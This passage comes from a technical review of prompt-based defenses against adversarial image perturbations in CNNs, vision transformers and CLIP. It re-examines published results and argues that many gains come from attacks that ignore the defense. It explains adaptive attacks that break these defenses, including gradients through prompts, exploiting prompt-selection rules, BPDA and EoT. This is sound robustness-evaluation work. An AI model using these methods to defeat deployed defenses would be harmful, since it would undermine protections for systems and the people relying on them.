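Two other results fit this reading. The universal pair of prompts already reached 31.81 percent under AutoAttack, with slightly higher clean accuracy than the class-wise version. PAP's results also hardly changed when it used C-AVP's rule of trying every prompt, with accuracies of 86.59 percent on clean images, 38.33 percent under AutoAttack, 83.88 percent under Carlini-Wagner and 70.24 percent under DDN. The same change of rule had lowered C-AVP's clean accuracy by 40 points. PAP's ten prompts evidently have much more similar effects than C-AVP's,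 and none acts as a strong trigger for its own class.

The mismatch loss may explain the 5.5 points that class-wise prompts add under AutoAttack. It trains the cat prompts to lower the "cat" score on attacked pictures of other animals, while the natural loss trains them to preserve that score on clean pictures of cats. Each label's prompts could therefore learn to correct false predictions of that label, which is necessary when the classifier's first prediction determines which prompts are used.

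Xu and colleagues removed three of the four losses one at a time. In the next table, robust accuracy is the average over AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner and DDN for the normally trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| Training losses | Clean | Average robust |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 87.12 | 61.27 |
| Without the natural loss | 48.27 | 41.35 |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 83.64 | 61.56 |
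| Without the mismatch loss | 10.01 | 10.43 |

Removing the reconstruction loss lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points but does not reduce robustness on this model, although Xu and colleagues write that removing any of the losses does damage. Removing the natural loss lowers clean accuracy by almost 39 points, because no other term in the objective trains the prompts to keep clean images recognizable to the classifier.

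The last row is harder to explain because both of its figures are at chance level. A prompt that acts as a trigger for its own class would explain low robust accuracy but not low clean accuracy, because a clean image nearly always gets the prompts for its true class, and the remaining losses train exactly that combination. C-AVP lost little clean accuracy under the same rule for choosing prompts. Either training failed in some other way without the mismatch loss, or this run used a different rule. If it tried every prompt and all ten were triggers, accuracy would fall to about chance. The result shows that PAP depends on the mismatch loss, but the reason is unclear.

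### Attacks without access to the model

Xu and colleagues also simulated attackers who can't see the ResNet18's weights. They ran a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute model, here VGG19, and then uses it against the ResNet18. They also ran Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack.

| Defense on ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack from VGG19 | DDN from VGG19 | Square Attack, 200 queries |
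|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.91 | 53.46 | 22.10 |
| C-AVP, following the predicted label | 17.27 | 52.87 | 22.64 |
| Frequency prompts | 19.37 | 53.85 | 26.43 |
| PAP | 51.90 | 74.79 | 61.38 |

PAP again does much better than the other two defenses. The transfer attacks are oblivious in any case, because VGG19 has no prompts in front of it. They also represent a realistic attacker who knows the task but not the target model or its defense, and the gain of 35 points under AutoAttack is meaningful against such an attacker.

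The Square Attack result depends on which model the attack queried. A real attacker would query the deployed system, prompts included, and would adapt to the prompts without having to know them. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether their test worked this way. Even if it did, 200 queries is few, since the version in AutoAttack may use up to 5,000.

### Moving the prompts to other networks

When Xu and colleagues transferred C-AVP's prompts from the ResNet18 to a WideResNet28-10, accuracy fell to chance, but PAP's prompts still work after the same transfer. The next table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks using prompts learned on a ResNet18, again in percent and with AutoAttack at 8/255. Swin is a vision transformer.

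| New target model and data | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 93.13 → 87.65 | 34.28 | 81.33 | 65.65 |
| WideResNet28-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.42 → 87.83 | 41.81 | 81.88 | 69.19 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 88.98 → 84.82 | 10.13 | 77.97 | 49.15 |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet | 59.40 → 49.30 | 7.39 | 38.66 | 31.26 |
| WideResNet28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 66.62 → 54.93 | 6.88 | 40.90 | 34.05 |

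Xu and colleagues present this as a practical advantage because a defender could train the prompts once and use them on several models. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet28-10 did better under AutoAttack with prompts trained for another model than the ResNet18 did with its own. On Tiny-ImageNet, the WideResNet28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.33 percent with its own prompts and 6.88 percent with prompts trained for another model, though its clean accuracy was higher with its own.

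So the prompts seem to act more like a general distortion than a way of exploiting a peculiarity of one network. Like Gaussian blur, which needs no training, this distortion seems to disrupt fragile perturbations while remaining tolerable to convolutional networks. The published ablations don't compare the prompts with random phase shifts of the same size, which would separate the effect of disturbing the phases from the effect of what PAP learns.

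Swin is the exception, with only 10.13 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, although its accuracy on clean images and under Carlini-Wagner held up well. PAP was trained on perturbations computed against a convolutional network, and those computed against a transformer may use different frequency components. If so, Carlini-Wagner perturbations would still be easy to undo because they stop just past the decision boundary, but AutoAttack can use its full budget of 8/255 to push an image further across.

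## Do prompts work better inside a vision transformer or a vision-language model?

Learned prompts inside a vision transformer can give moderate robustness even against an attacker who knows them, but the best result of this kind also retrains some of the network's weights. In a vision-language model such as CLIP, the prompt can be part of the text, but text prompts help mainly when the image encoder is already robust. Methods that tune a new prompt for every test image have high reported robust accuracy on ordinary CLIP models. Most of that accuracy comes from averaging predictions over altered copies of the image, and the main tests used attacks that were not designed to account for the defense.

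### Extra tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector called a token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. A token prompt is a set of extra learned tokens added to this sequence, leaving the image unchanged.

Prompt tokens can affect how far a perturbation spreads. Suppose a patch gives half of its attention to itself and half to a neighbor that the attacker has altered. If a prompt token takes half of the total, the patch's share and the neighbor's share each fall to a quarter. The prompt therefore has to reduce the altered neighbor's influence without losing too much information from the image.

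A designer can insert prompt tokens once, before the first layer, or give every layer its own set. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) tests both on a transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained without adversarial examples.

The first experiment used ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, adjusting only the prompts and a new final layer. The training attacks used the gradients of the frozen transformer without its prompts. With prompt tokens before the first layer only, the results looked excellent, at 93.21 percent clean accuracy and 87.62 percent under ten-step PGD attacks that were also computed without the prompts.

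FGSM, a weaker attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, did more damage than the ten-step attack, reducing accuracy to 78.92 percent. Ten steps should do at least as much harm as one, so this reversal is a standard warning sign that the attack is relying on misleading gradients. When Eskandar and colleagues ran PGD through the prompted network, accuracy fell to 1.15 percent.

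They call this gradient obfuscation, but the misleading gradients came from the network without prompts. The prompted network's own gradients evidently worked well, since the attack that used them succeeded almost every time. The multi-step attack probably did worse because its extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the unprompted network. Both the first tests and the training were oblivious, in the sense used here.

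### How ADAPT trains the prompts

ADAPT puts the current prompts inside the training attack, as Chen and colleagues did for pixel prompts. With $p$ for the prompts, each attack searches for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(p, x+\delta), y).$$

Each update then lowers the clean loss plus a weighted loss on the attacked image. This second loss is either the cross-entropy with the true label or the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities for the attacked image have moved from those for the clean image. ADAPT places its prompts differently from the pixel method and, unlike that method, also trains the final layer and the patch embedding, which turns patches into tokens.

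The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, with all attacks computed through the prompts. The Carlini-Wagner column shows results for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, so the attack has a fixed budget. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that keeps predictions on clean and attacked images similar.

| Method | Weights trained | Clean | PGD-10 | Carlini-Wagner loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
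| Ordinary adversarial training of prompts | 820,000 | 94.84 | 3.04 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 820,000 | 79.05 | 38.27 | 35.94 | 19.90 |
| ADAPT, KL divergence | 820,000 | 68.43 | 40.21 | 35.90 | 18.05 |
| Adversarial training of the whole network | 86 million | 82.42 | 53.41 | 46.67 | 34.77 |
| TRADES on the whole network | 86 million | 84.02 | 54.19 | 47.45 | 36.48 |

ADAPT trains just under 1 percent as many weights as full fine-tuning. Its headline robust accuracy of about 40 percent was measured under PGD-10 and falls to roughly half that under AutoAttack. Full fine-tuning has higher clean accuracy than ADAPT and higher robust accuracy under every attack in the table.

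Eskandar and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget, so these numbers can be compared with one another but not with results from other papers. The AutoAttack results also need some caution, because prompts trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, had 15.25 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 12.10 percent under PGD-10. AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should have been lower on the same images and at the same budget.

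A gradient-free test supports the main finding. RayS, an attack that needs only the labels a system returns, reduced accuracy to 5.06 percent with ordinarily trained prompts but only to 43.05 percent with ADAPT. An attacker can therefore break the ordinary prompts without knowing they exist. A transfer attack from other models misleadingly ranked the ordinary prompts higher, at 66.55 percent compared with 58.21 percent for ADAPT.

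### How much of ADAPT is prompting?

Nearly three quarters of the weights ADAPT trains are in the patch embedding, which is part of the pretrained network. An ablation on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy version measures the effects of the patch embedding and the prompt tokens separately. The PGD-10 attack again computed gradients through the prompts, and every version in the ablation trained a new final layer.

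| What ADAPT trains | Weights trained | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the first layer | 19,000 | 44.72 | 15.24 |
| Tokens in every layer | 230,000 | 67.45 | 26.75 |
| Tokens before the first layer, patch embedding | 600,000 | 67.80 | 29.44 |
| Tokens in every layer, patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05 | 38.27 |

The best robust accuracy is 26.75 percent with the patch embedding frozen. Retraining the embedding adds between 11 and 14 points, so the full method partly relies on lightly fine-tuning the target model. The prompt tokens also contribute to robustness, especially when every layer has its own.

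That advantage comes partly from where the tokens are placed, not only from the number of trained weights. Eskandar and colleagues distributed 96 tokens across layers in different ways while holding the number of trained weights constant. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 18.34 percent with all 96 in the first layer, 24.83 percent with 24 in each of the first four layers, and 25.17 percent with eight in each of the twelve layers. They suggest that tokens at the input only change what a vulnerable network receives, while tokens in later layers change how it extracts features. Pixel prompts have the same limitation as input tokens.

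### Prompts in the text that CLIP reads

CLIP has an image encoder $F$ and a text encoder $G$. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, describe its classification as retrieval: the model compares the picture's features with those of a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. With $t_c$ for the description of class $c$, the probability is

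$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(F(x), G(t_c))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(F(x), G(t_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature τ is usually 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If the similarity is 0.25 for "dog" and 0.23 for "cat", and these are the only two classes, "dog" gets a probability of 88 percent.

A text prompt replaces "a photo of a" with learned vectors. This changes the class descriptions and so moves the decision boundaries, much as retraining the final layer of an ordinary classifier does. It doesn't change the picture or its features $F(x)$, so it can help only if the attacked picture's features still contain enough information to tell the classes apart. Because it is not a visual prompt, it serves here only as a comparison.

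Li and colleagues tested visual and text prompts on the same adversarially trained CLIP, and the text prompts did much better. Compared with hand-written prompts, one learned word in the text raised average clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 4/255 by 8.5 points. The visual prompt gained less than three points on either measure.

In the best setting, text prompts raised clean accuracy by 26.4 points, to about 59 percent, and robust accuracy by 16.7 points, to about 27 percent. Their robustness roughly matches that of Li and colleagues' retrained final layer, as expected if both methods mostly move decision boundaries.

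Adversarial text prompts fail without a robust image encoder. *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) reprints a test of Li and colleagues' method on an ordinary CLIP with a ResNet50 encoder. Across eight datasets, the method had 11.4 percent clean accuracy and 2.6 percent robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The same CLIP with hand-written prompts had 53.2 percent clean accuracy, so the model lost most of its clean accuracy to adversarial training of the text and gained almost no robustness.

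### Prompts tuned on each test picture

Some defenses learn a separate prompt for each picture when it arrives. Since the true label is unknown, they create several views of the picture by cropping, flipping or otherwise altering it, then adjust the prompt to make the predictions more confident. They usually measure confidence by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when the probabilities are equal. They reset the prompt after each picture.

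*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes both the text prompt and tokens in the image encoder, starting from prompts adversarially trained on ImageNet. It keeps the views with the lowest entropy and takes one tuning step to reduce the entropy of their averaged prediction. A second loss term pulls the mean and variance of each layer's features toward values computed in advance on ImageNet, partly with clean prompts and partly with adversarially trained ones.

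In what Wang and colleagues call a white-box threat model, the attacker knows the target model's architecture and weights and perturbs the image before inference begins. The attack formula includes CLIP's two encoders but no prompts, so the attack does not account for prompt tuning.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, tune only the text prompt and argue that averaging predictions before computing the entropy can mislead the tuning. With $p^b$ for the prediction on view $b$, $\bar p$ for the average over $B$ views and $H$ for entropy,

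$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H(p^b) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The second sum measures disagreement among the views. For example, an attacked picture of a dog might get a probability of 0.98 for "cat", while an altered view of it gets 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". The average favors "cat" at 0.64. Its entropy is 0.65, of which 0.30 is disagreement, and pulling the altered view toward "cat" is an easy way to reduce that part.

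R-TPT drops the disagreement term and minimizes each view's own entropy, which pushes the altered view further toward "dog". The model is already so confident about the attacked original that this image has little influence on the tuning.

R-TPT then averages the predictions, giving more weight to views whose image features resemble those of their nearest neighbors. An attacked original usually has different features from its altered views, so its weight falls close to zero. The standard setup uses 63 altered views plus the original. Sheng and colleagues computed the attacks on CLIP before any tuning, reasoning that real attackers have the public model but don't know the deployed defense.

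*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) keeps R-TPT's entropy objective but changes how the views are made and combined. Its method, A-TPT, uses 64 views and selects a tenth of them for one step of text tuning. It uses attention from the last two layers to estimate which patches matter for recognition, and is meant to alter those patches less than the background. The published formula and settings would alter them more, so one of the two presumably contains an error. The final average gives less weight to views whose attention is scattered.

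On CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, A-TPT averaged 63.0 percent accuracy on clean images and 45.7 percent under PGD-100 at 4/255 across eight datasets. In the same test, R-TPT averaged 61.1 percent on clean images and 39.9 percent under attack. Hai and colleagues tuned the prompts after generating the attack, and they do not report results for an attack computed through the tuning or the augmented views.

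Hai and colleagues also compare A-TPT with adversarially fine-tuned models, but the robust accuracies they report for those models look too high. In their tests, TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP, had 66.9 percent accuracy on clean pictures of pets and 63.7 percent under attack. Kim and Um measured the same clean accuracy but only 18.5 percent robust accuracy, with the same attack and perturbation budget. Hai and colleagues may have computed their attacks on the original CLIP and transferred them to TeCoA.

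### The prompt or the averaging?

Later re-evaluations separate the effects of tuning and averaging. Kim and Um tested several methods on the ResNet50 version of CLIP with 15 altered views, against seven-step PGD at 1/255. TPT, an earlier method that tunes the text prompt but classifies only the original picture, averaged 1.2 percent robust accuracy over ten datasets. Averaging the views without tuning gave 34.2 percent, and R-TPT gave 40.4 percent.

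Sheng and colleagues' results, with 63 views, show the same pattern. Their robust accuracies for aircraft repeat the clean ones, evidently by mistake. Over the other seven datasets, robust accuracy is 0.5 percent for CLIP alone, 44.8 percent for plain averaging and 49.9 percent for R-TPT. Plain averaging therefore achieves about nine tenths of R-TPT's robust accuracy without learning a prompt. R-TPT's advantage in clean accuracy is also modest, at 58.9 against 55.5 percent.

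SS-TPT, a rival method by Kim and Um, scores each view by how stable its prediction is under slight changes and how close its features are to those of the other views. The scores guide both the tuning and the final average. The number of views greatly affected accuracy on Caltech101, a set of photographs of common objects. The table gives accuracy in percent under the same attack at 1/255.

| Method | 1 altered view | 15 altered views | 63 altered views |
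|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no tuning | 17.6 | 67.9 | 74.8 |
| R-TPT | 23.6 | 69.3 | 79.8 |
| SS-TPT | 52.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 |

SS-TPT does much better with few views, mainly because it uses its scores to weight the final average rather than because it learns better prompts. In Kim and Um's ablation over ten datasets, using the scores only in tuning raised robust accuracy from 40.8 to 42.0 percent. Using them only to weight the final average raised it to 45.5 percent, and using them for both raised it to 46.8 percent. Results on Caltech101 also changed little when Kim and Um tuned the image encoder or visual prompts instead of the text.

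A-TPT's ablation is consistent with this. Its baseline, which already tunes the text prompt and averages the views, reaches 31.8 percent robust accuracy. Changing the views and their weights while keeping the same tuning objective raises this to 45.7 percent.

TAPT fared worst among the defenses that use many views. On the ViT-B/16 version, with 15 altered views and PGD-100 at 4/255, it kept 11.4 percent accuracy, compared with 20.0 percent for plain averaging and 39.1 percent for R-TPT. But Kim and Um had removed the adversarially trained starting prompts, so their test shows only how little the tuning contributes by itself. Wang and colleagues report that the full method improves on the original CLIP by at least 48.9 points under AutoAttack.

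Prompt tuning also adds almost nothing on a robust encoder. With the TeCoA version of CLIP at 4/255, Kim and Um measured 11.6 percent robust accuracy without a test-time defense, 17.4 percent with plain averaging and 17.5 percent with R-TPT. Clean accuracy fell from 32.3 to 27.9 percent with R-TPT.

### An attack through the tuning

Kim and Um also attacked SS-TPT through its complete pipeline, a kind of test that has defeated many earlier defenses that optimize at test time. The attack followed gradients through the views and the tuning, used smooth approximations for operations that block gradients, and averaged over ten random draws at each of its seven steps. With a perturbation limit of 1/255 and 15 altered views, SS-TPT's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 69.3 percent on Caltech101 and from 34.6 to 22.1 percent on textures.

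R-TPT's figures in the same comparison are 66.2 and 18.9 percent, but R-TPT and the other baselines were probably tested on images made to fool SS-TPT. Kim and Um describe only an attack built for SS-TPT. TTC, a defense in their table that tunes no prompts, scored higher on Caltech101 under this supposedly stronger attack (54.5 percent) than under ordinary PGD (47.4 percent). An attack designed for TTC should have reduced its accuracy at least as much as PGD did.

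## Do the gains survive an attacker who knows the prompts?

Most published gains do not survive an attacker who knows the prompts. Xu and colleagues attacked three defenses through their prompts on a normally trained ResNet18. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.01 percent with C-AVP, 0.88 percent with frequency prompts and 17.64 percent with PAP. PAP's true accuracy under attack is probably lower, because it was still falling quickly when the attack stopped and the attack did not target PAP's rule for choosing prompts. On an adversarially trained model, PAP kept 47.04 percent accuracy, but nearly all of that comes from the model's weights.

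### What the attack has to include

Write $P_k(x)$ for the picture $x$ with prompt $k$ added, and $k(x)$ for the prompt that the defense chooses for $x$. An attack on the complete pipeline solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\Big(f_\theta\big(P_{k(x+\delta)}(x+\delta)\big),\; y\Big).$$

The perturbation δ appears twice because it changes both the image and the choice of prompt. An attack that omits either effect only partly accounts for the defense.

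Computing gradients through the prompt is usually easy. A pixel prompt or an added frequency prompt is a constant shift, and a phase prompt is a linear operation. An amplitude prompt is not linear, and it can enlarge the attacker's change. Suppose a slow wave in a four-pixel row has the values 0.01, 0, −0.01, 0, and the prompt raises its amplitude by 0.1. The classifier then receives 0.11, 0, −0.11, 0. If the attacker adds 0, 0.01, 0, −0.01 to the original row, the wave's phase shifts by 45 degrees, and the prompt strengthens the wave in its new position. The classifier now receives about 0.08, 0.08, −0.08, −0.08. The attacker's change of 0.01 in the second pixel has become a change of about 0.08, which an attack that treated the prompt as a constant addition would miss.

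The choice of prompt is harder to attack, and the best approach depends on the rule.

- If the defense tries every prompt, it compares each class's confidence under that class's own prompt. The attacker can raise the highest of the wrong classes' confidences and lower the true one, using ordinary gradients.
- If the defense follows the predicted label, the attacker can pick a wrong label such as "cat" and look for a perturbation that does two things at once: it makes the bare model answer "cat", and it keeps the answer wrong after the defense adds the cat prompt. With ten classes, the attacker can try all nine wrong labels. It can also leave the first answer correct and attack only the second run.
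- If the defense takes the prompt with the nearest prototype, a small change to the picture usually leaves the choice as it was. The gradient of the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere, although a larger change could switch the prompt.

The standard way around such zero gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forward and a smooth substitute backward. For the nearest-prototype rule, the substitute could be a weighted mixture of prompts. If two prototypes are at distances of 1.0 and 1.2, a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 gives their prompts weights of 0.88 and 0.12. These weights change smoothly with the pixels, so the gradient shows which pixels would bring the second prompt closer to being chosen. For defenses that repeatedly adjust the picture, a common substitute is the identity, which treats the adjusted picture as if it were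 the original.

When a defense is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). A single draw can send the attack in the wrong direction, because the gradient for one pixel might be +3 on one draw and −2 on the next. Croce and colleagues used between 4 and 200 draws, depending on the defense. A fixed set of prompts has no randomness, so the attacker needs EoT only if the defense samples its prompts or alters the image at random.

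Croce and colleagues also recommend checking every result with attacks that need no gradients, such as Square Attack and RayS. Both work by querying the whole system, including the selection rule, and require no knowledge of its internals. They add that an adaptive attack should always do at least as much damage as a non-adaptive one. If it does less, the tester has made a mistake or the gradients are misleading. The attack also needs enough steps that adding more doesn't change the result.

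### Attacking PAP through its prompts

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might obtain the prompts, and they tested this case with the attack

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\Big(f_\theta\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\phi_{x+\delta}+p_{\phi,y},\;\; \xi_{x+\delta}+w\,p_{\xi,y})\big),\; y\Big).$$

They retrained each defense against a ten-step version of this attack that used the defense's own prompts, then tested it against 20- and 40-step versions. They do not state the perturbation budget for this test, but their other L∞ experiments used 8/255. All figures are percentages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

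| Target model | Defense | Clean | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | Frequency prompts | 94.35 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Normally trained | C-AVP | 77.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Normally trained | PAP | 90.44 | 27.95 | 17.64 |
| Adversarially trained | Frequency prompts | 78.30 | 32.44 | 32.22 |
| Adversarially trained | C-AVP | 83.08 | 45.32 | 45.08 |
| Adversarially trained | PAP | 84.70 | 47.94 | 47.04 |

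PAP is clearly the strongest of the three on the normally trained model, but its result had not converged. Doubling the attack from 20 to 40 steps broke about 1,000 more of the 10,000 test pictures, or 37 percent of those that had survived 20 steps. As an illustration, if every further doubling removed the same share, accuracy would be about 11 percent at 80 steps and 7 percent at 160, though the fall could also level off. The 17.64 percent measured at 40 steps is therefore only an upper bound on PAP's robust accuracy.

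Such a steep fall is unusual. Adversarially trained models normally lose little accuracy when an attack goes from 20 to 40 steps, and the one in the table lost less than a point. The prompts may have learned to stall the ten-step attack used in training, which would give less protection as the attack got longer. Xu and colleagues do not report longer runs, random restarts or a gradient-free attack on the retrained prompts, any of which would help to test this.

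The attack formula also always uses the prompts $p_y$ for the true class, while PAP uses the prompts for the label that the bare model predicts. Suppose the attacker perturbs a picture of a dog until the classifier, with the dog prompts added, predicts "cat". The bare model may predict "horse" for the same picture, and PAP then adds the horse prompts, which were not used in the attack. If the final prediction is "dog", the picture counts as robust, although an attack that accounted for how PAP chooses prompts would have continued perturbing it. PAP's prompts have fairly similar effects across classes, so the error may be small, but it can only make the defense look better.

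The prompts that kept 17.64 percent accuracy under the adaptive attack had been retrained, so they are not the standard prompts that reached 37.34 percent under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues don't report how the standard prompts perform under the adaptive attack or how the retrained prompts perform under the oblivious attacks. The standard prompts would presumably do worse than the retrained ones under the adaptive attack, because they were trained on a different attack. A real attacker can try both kinds of attack on each image and needs only one to work.

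The adaptive attack could barely lower the two older defenses' accuracy on the normally trained model, because both were already below 1 percent under AutoAttack when C-AVP used the predicted label.

The results on the adversarially trained model look better, but the table doesn't include that model without prompts. Without prompts, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.94 percent. AutoAttack is normally at least as strong as a 40-step gradient attack with the same budget, so the model's accuracy under the table's 40-step attack should be at least that high. If so, PAP adds at most about two points of robustness, and C-AVP adds essentially none.

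Frequency prompts lower this model's accuracy under attack to 32.22 percent, almost 13 points below the bare model's AutoAttack result. In Xu and colleagues' main test, where the attack appears to have ignored the prompts, the same method seemed to raise robust accuracy by 6.6 points. The two tests used separately trained prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the method helps or hurts depending on whether the attacker knows about it.

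### Gaussian blur as a control

Attacks such as DDN tend to disrupt edges, so Xu and colleagues tested whether PAP works merely by blurring them. They blurred the test images with a Gaussian filter and measured accuracy with and without prompts. The results are again percentages on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255 and no stated budget for the other two attacks.

| Target model | Defense | Clean | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | DDN |
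|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | None | 94.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Normally trained | Blur | 70.57 | 25.92 | 56.79 | 40.10 |
| Normally trained | Blur and PAP | 67.83 | 46.57 | 65.38 | 58.85 |
| Adversarially trained | None | 84.22 | 44.94 | 0.84 | 2.97 |
| Adversarially trained | Blur | 78.55 | 55.51 | 57.78 | 54.77 |
| Adversarially trained | Blur and PAP | 77.01 | 57.41 | 64.57 | 61.68 |

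On the normally trained model, adding PAP to blurring raised accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 20 points. This supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion that PAP does something other than blur edges. Adding C-AVP or frequency prompts to the blur changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than a point.

The control result is better evidence about the attacks than about PAP. A Gaussian blur has no learned parameters and wasn't designed to resist an attacker, yet on the adversarially trained model it reached 55.51 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.31 percent for PAP without blur. If these figures measured robustness, a standard image filter would be a better defense than the learned prompts, though it would lower clean accuracy by about six points.

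As with PAP's prompts, the Carlini-Wagner results make it very unlikely that the attacks accounted for the blur. The perturbation had no size limit, so an attacker who knew about the blur could, in the extreme, turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat. Yet accuracy with the blur was above 56 percent on both models.

Xu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they don't specify how they generated the attacked pictures. It is an inference from their figures. The most natural explanation is that they computed the attacks on the bare models and then blurred the results. If so, the same attacked pictures probably also produced PAP's main results, which show a similar pattern. Dividing each robust accuracy by the clean accuracy shows how similar the two are on the normally trained model:

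| Defense | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| PAP | 92% | 76% | 43% |

Both defenses do best against Carlini-Wagner and worst against AutoAttack. An oblivious test would produce this order, because small changes easily undo minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini-Wagner. Xu and colleagues also set the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence parameter to zero, so its objective did not favor altering an image further once the label had changed.

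The gains on the adversarially trained model may come from how AutoAttack returns its results. Croce and colleagues point out that its standard code returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example or when the model already misclassified the image. This doesn't affect a test of the model that AutoAttack attacked, but it matters a great deal if the tester then puts a defense in front of that model.

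The adversarially trained model on its own withstood AutoAttack on 44.94 percent of pictures and misclassified 15.78 percent without any attack. With the standard code, about 61 percent of the "attacked" pictures would therefore be clean. An added defense can get the 44.94 percent right by preserving the model's correct answers, and it can raise its score further by correcting any of the remaining pictures. The score leaves out the additional pictures an attacker could break by exploiting the defense, because no attack has targeted the defense.

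Croce and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a defense that inserts a layer based on a differential equation. The underlying adversarially trained model had 53.9 percent robust accuracy. Adding the defense raised accuracy to 60.9 percent, an apparent gain of seven points, on images that AutoAttack had produced for the underlying model. They then used Auto-PGD to produce a different set of images for the same model, increasing the loss on every image even when the predicted label didn't change. On these images, accuracy with the defense was 52.2 percent, 1.7 points below the underlying model's robust accuracy. PAP's apparent gain on its adversarially trained model is 7.4 points, close to the seven points first measured for this defense.

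The blur may still give some protection against an attacker who knows about it. Blurring weakens any fine pattern, so the attacker has to rely on coarser ones, which tend to do less damage. Xu and colleagues do not report an attack through the blur, which would measure how much protection remains. Such an attack would take little compute, since blurring is a linear operation with simple gradients.

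### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree about frequency prompts

With the frequency prompts of Huang and colleagues, the masked autoencoder (MAE) had 69.3 percent accuracy under PGD but 15.9 percent under AutoAttack. Both attacks had the same perturbation budget of 1/255, so PGD missed adversarial examples that existed within that budget for more than half of the test images.

Huang and colleagues made the choice of prompt differentiable with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the candidates' scores and turns them into smooth weights. With this version, accuracy was 53.8 percent under PGD and 14.0 percent under AutoAttack. Because so much of the robustness remained, they conclude that it does not come from obfuscated gradients.

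This reply addresses only one possible obstacle, and other results in the same paper suggest that obstacle isn't the main one. The last column gives the gap in percentage points.

| MAE on ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Default prompts | 69.3 | 15.9 | 53.4 |
| Differentiable choice of prompt | 53.8 | 14.0 | 39.8 |
| One universal prompt | 35.2 | 3.8 | 31.4 |
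| Default prompts, no added scores | 70.3 | 16.1 | 54.2 |

Making the choice of prompt differentiable closes only a quarter of the gap. A universal prompt involves no choice, yet the gap is still 31 points, so the rule for choosing prompts cannot be the only reason PGD does so poorly.

The last row shows that the gap is just as large without adding the scores for the original and prompted pictures, so adding them is not the main cause. It was another plausible cause because, when both versions favor the same label, the sum makes the system more confident, and very high confidence can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy almost to zero.

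Part of the explanation may be that Huang and colleagues' PGD attack was weak. Its results also differed from AutoAttack's on undefended networks, which have no prompts to mislead an attack. A transformer pretrained with PeCo had 31.2 percent accuracy under PGD and 3.9 percent under AutoAttack at 0.5/255. For the prompted MAE, the PGD gradient calculation may also have left out the prompt. Huang and colleagues write that by default they calculated the gradient "only" within the classification branch, which could mean the classifier with the chosen prompt in place or the classifier alone.

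They also tested two attacks similar to PGD: BIM, which takes similar repeated steps, and MIM, which carries momentum from one step to the next. The default prompts kept 69.3 percent against BIM and 69.2 percent against MIM. These results add little evidence of robustness, because all three attacks follow much the same gradients and would fail for the same reasons.

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 56.8 percent with the default choice to 68.6 percent with the differentiable one. This rise is a warning sign, though Huang and colleagues treat it as especially reassuring. An attacker who gains access to more gradients can always ignore them, so a well-run attack should never become weaker. The random noise in Gumbel-softmax may have disrupted the attack, and Huang and colleagues don't mention averaging over it. They also seem to have changed the choice in both the defense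 itself and the gradient calculation, whereas BPDA would have kept the original choice in the forward run.

The change of rule affected AutoAttack much less, lowering accuracy by only about two points. AutoAttack's advantages over PGD here are a loss that resists rescaling and a search that needs no gradients, but Huang and colleagues do not report which of its attacks succeeded. The lower result, 14.0 percent, is the best available upper bound on the prompted MAE's robust accuracy at 1/255. The bare model scores zero, so a small gain may survive. But AutoAttack is designed for fixed classifiers and doesn't deliberately exploit the choice of prompt, so a tailored attack could lower the figure further.

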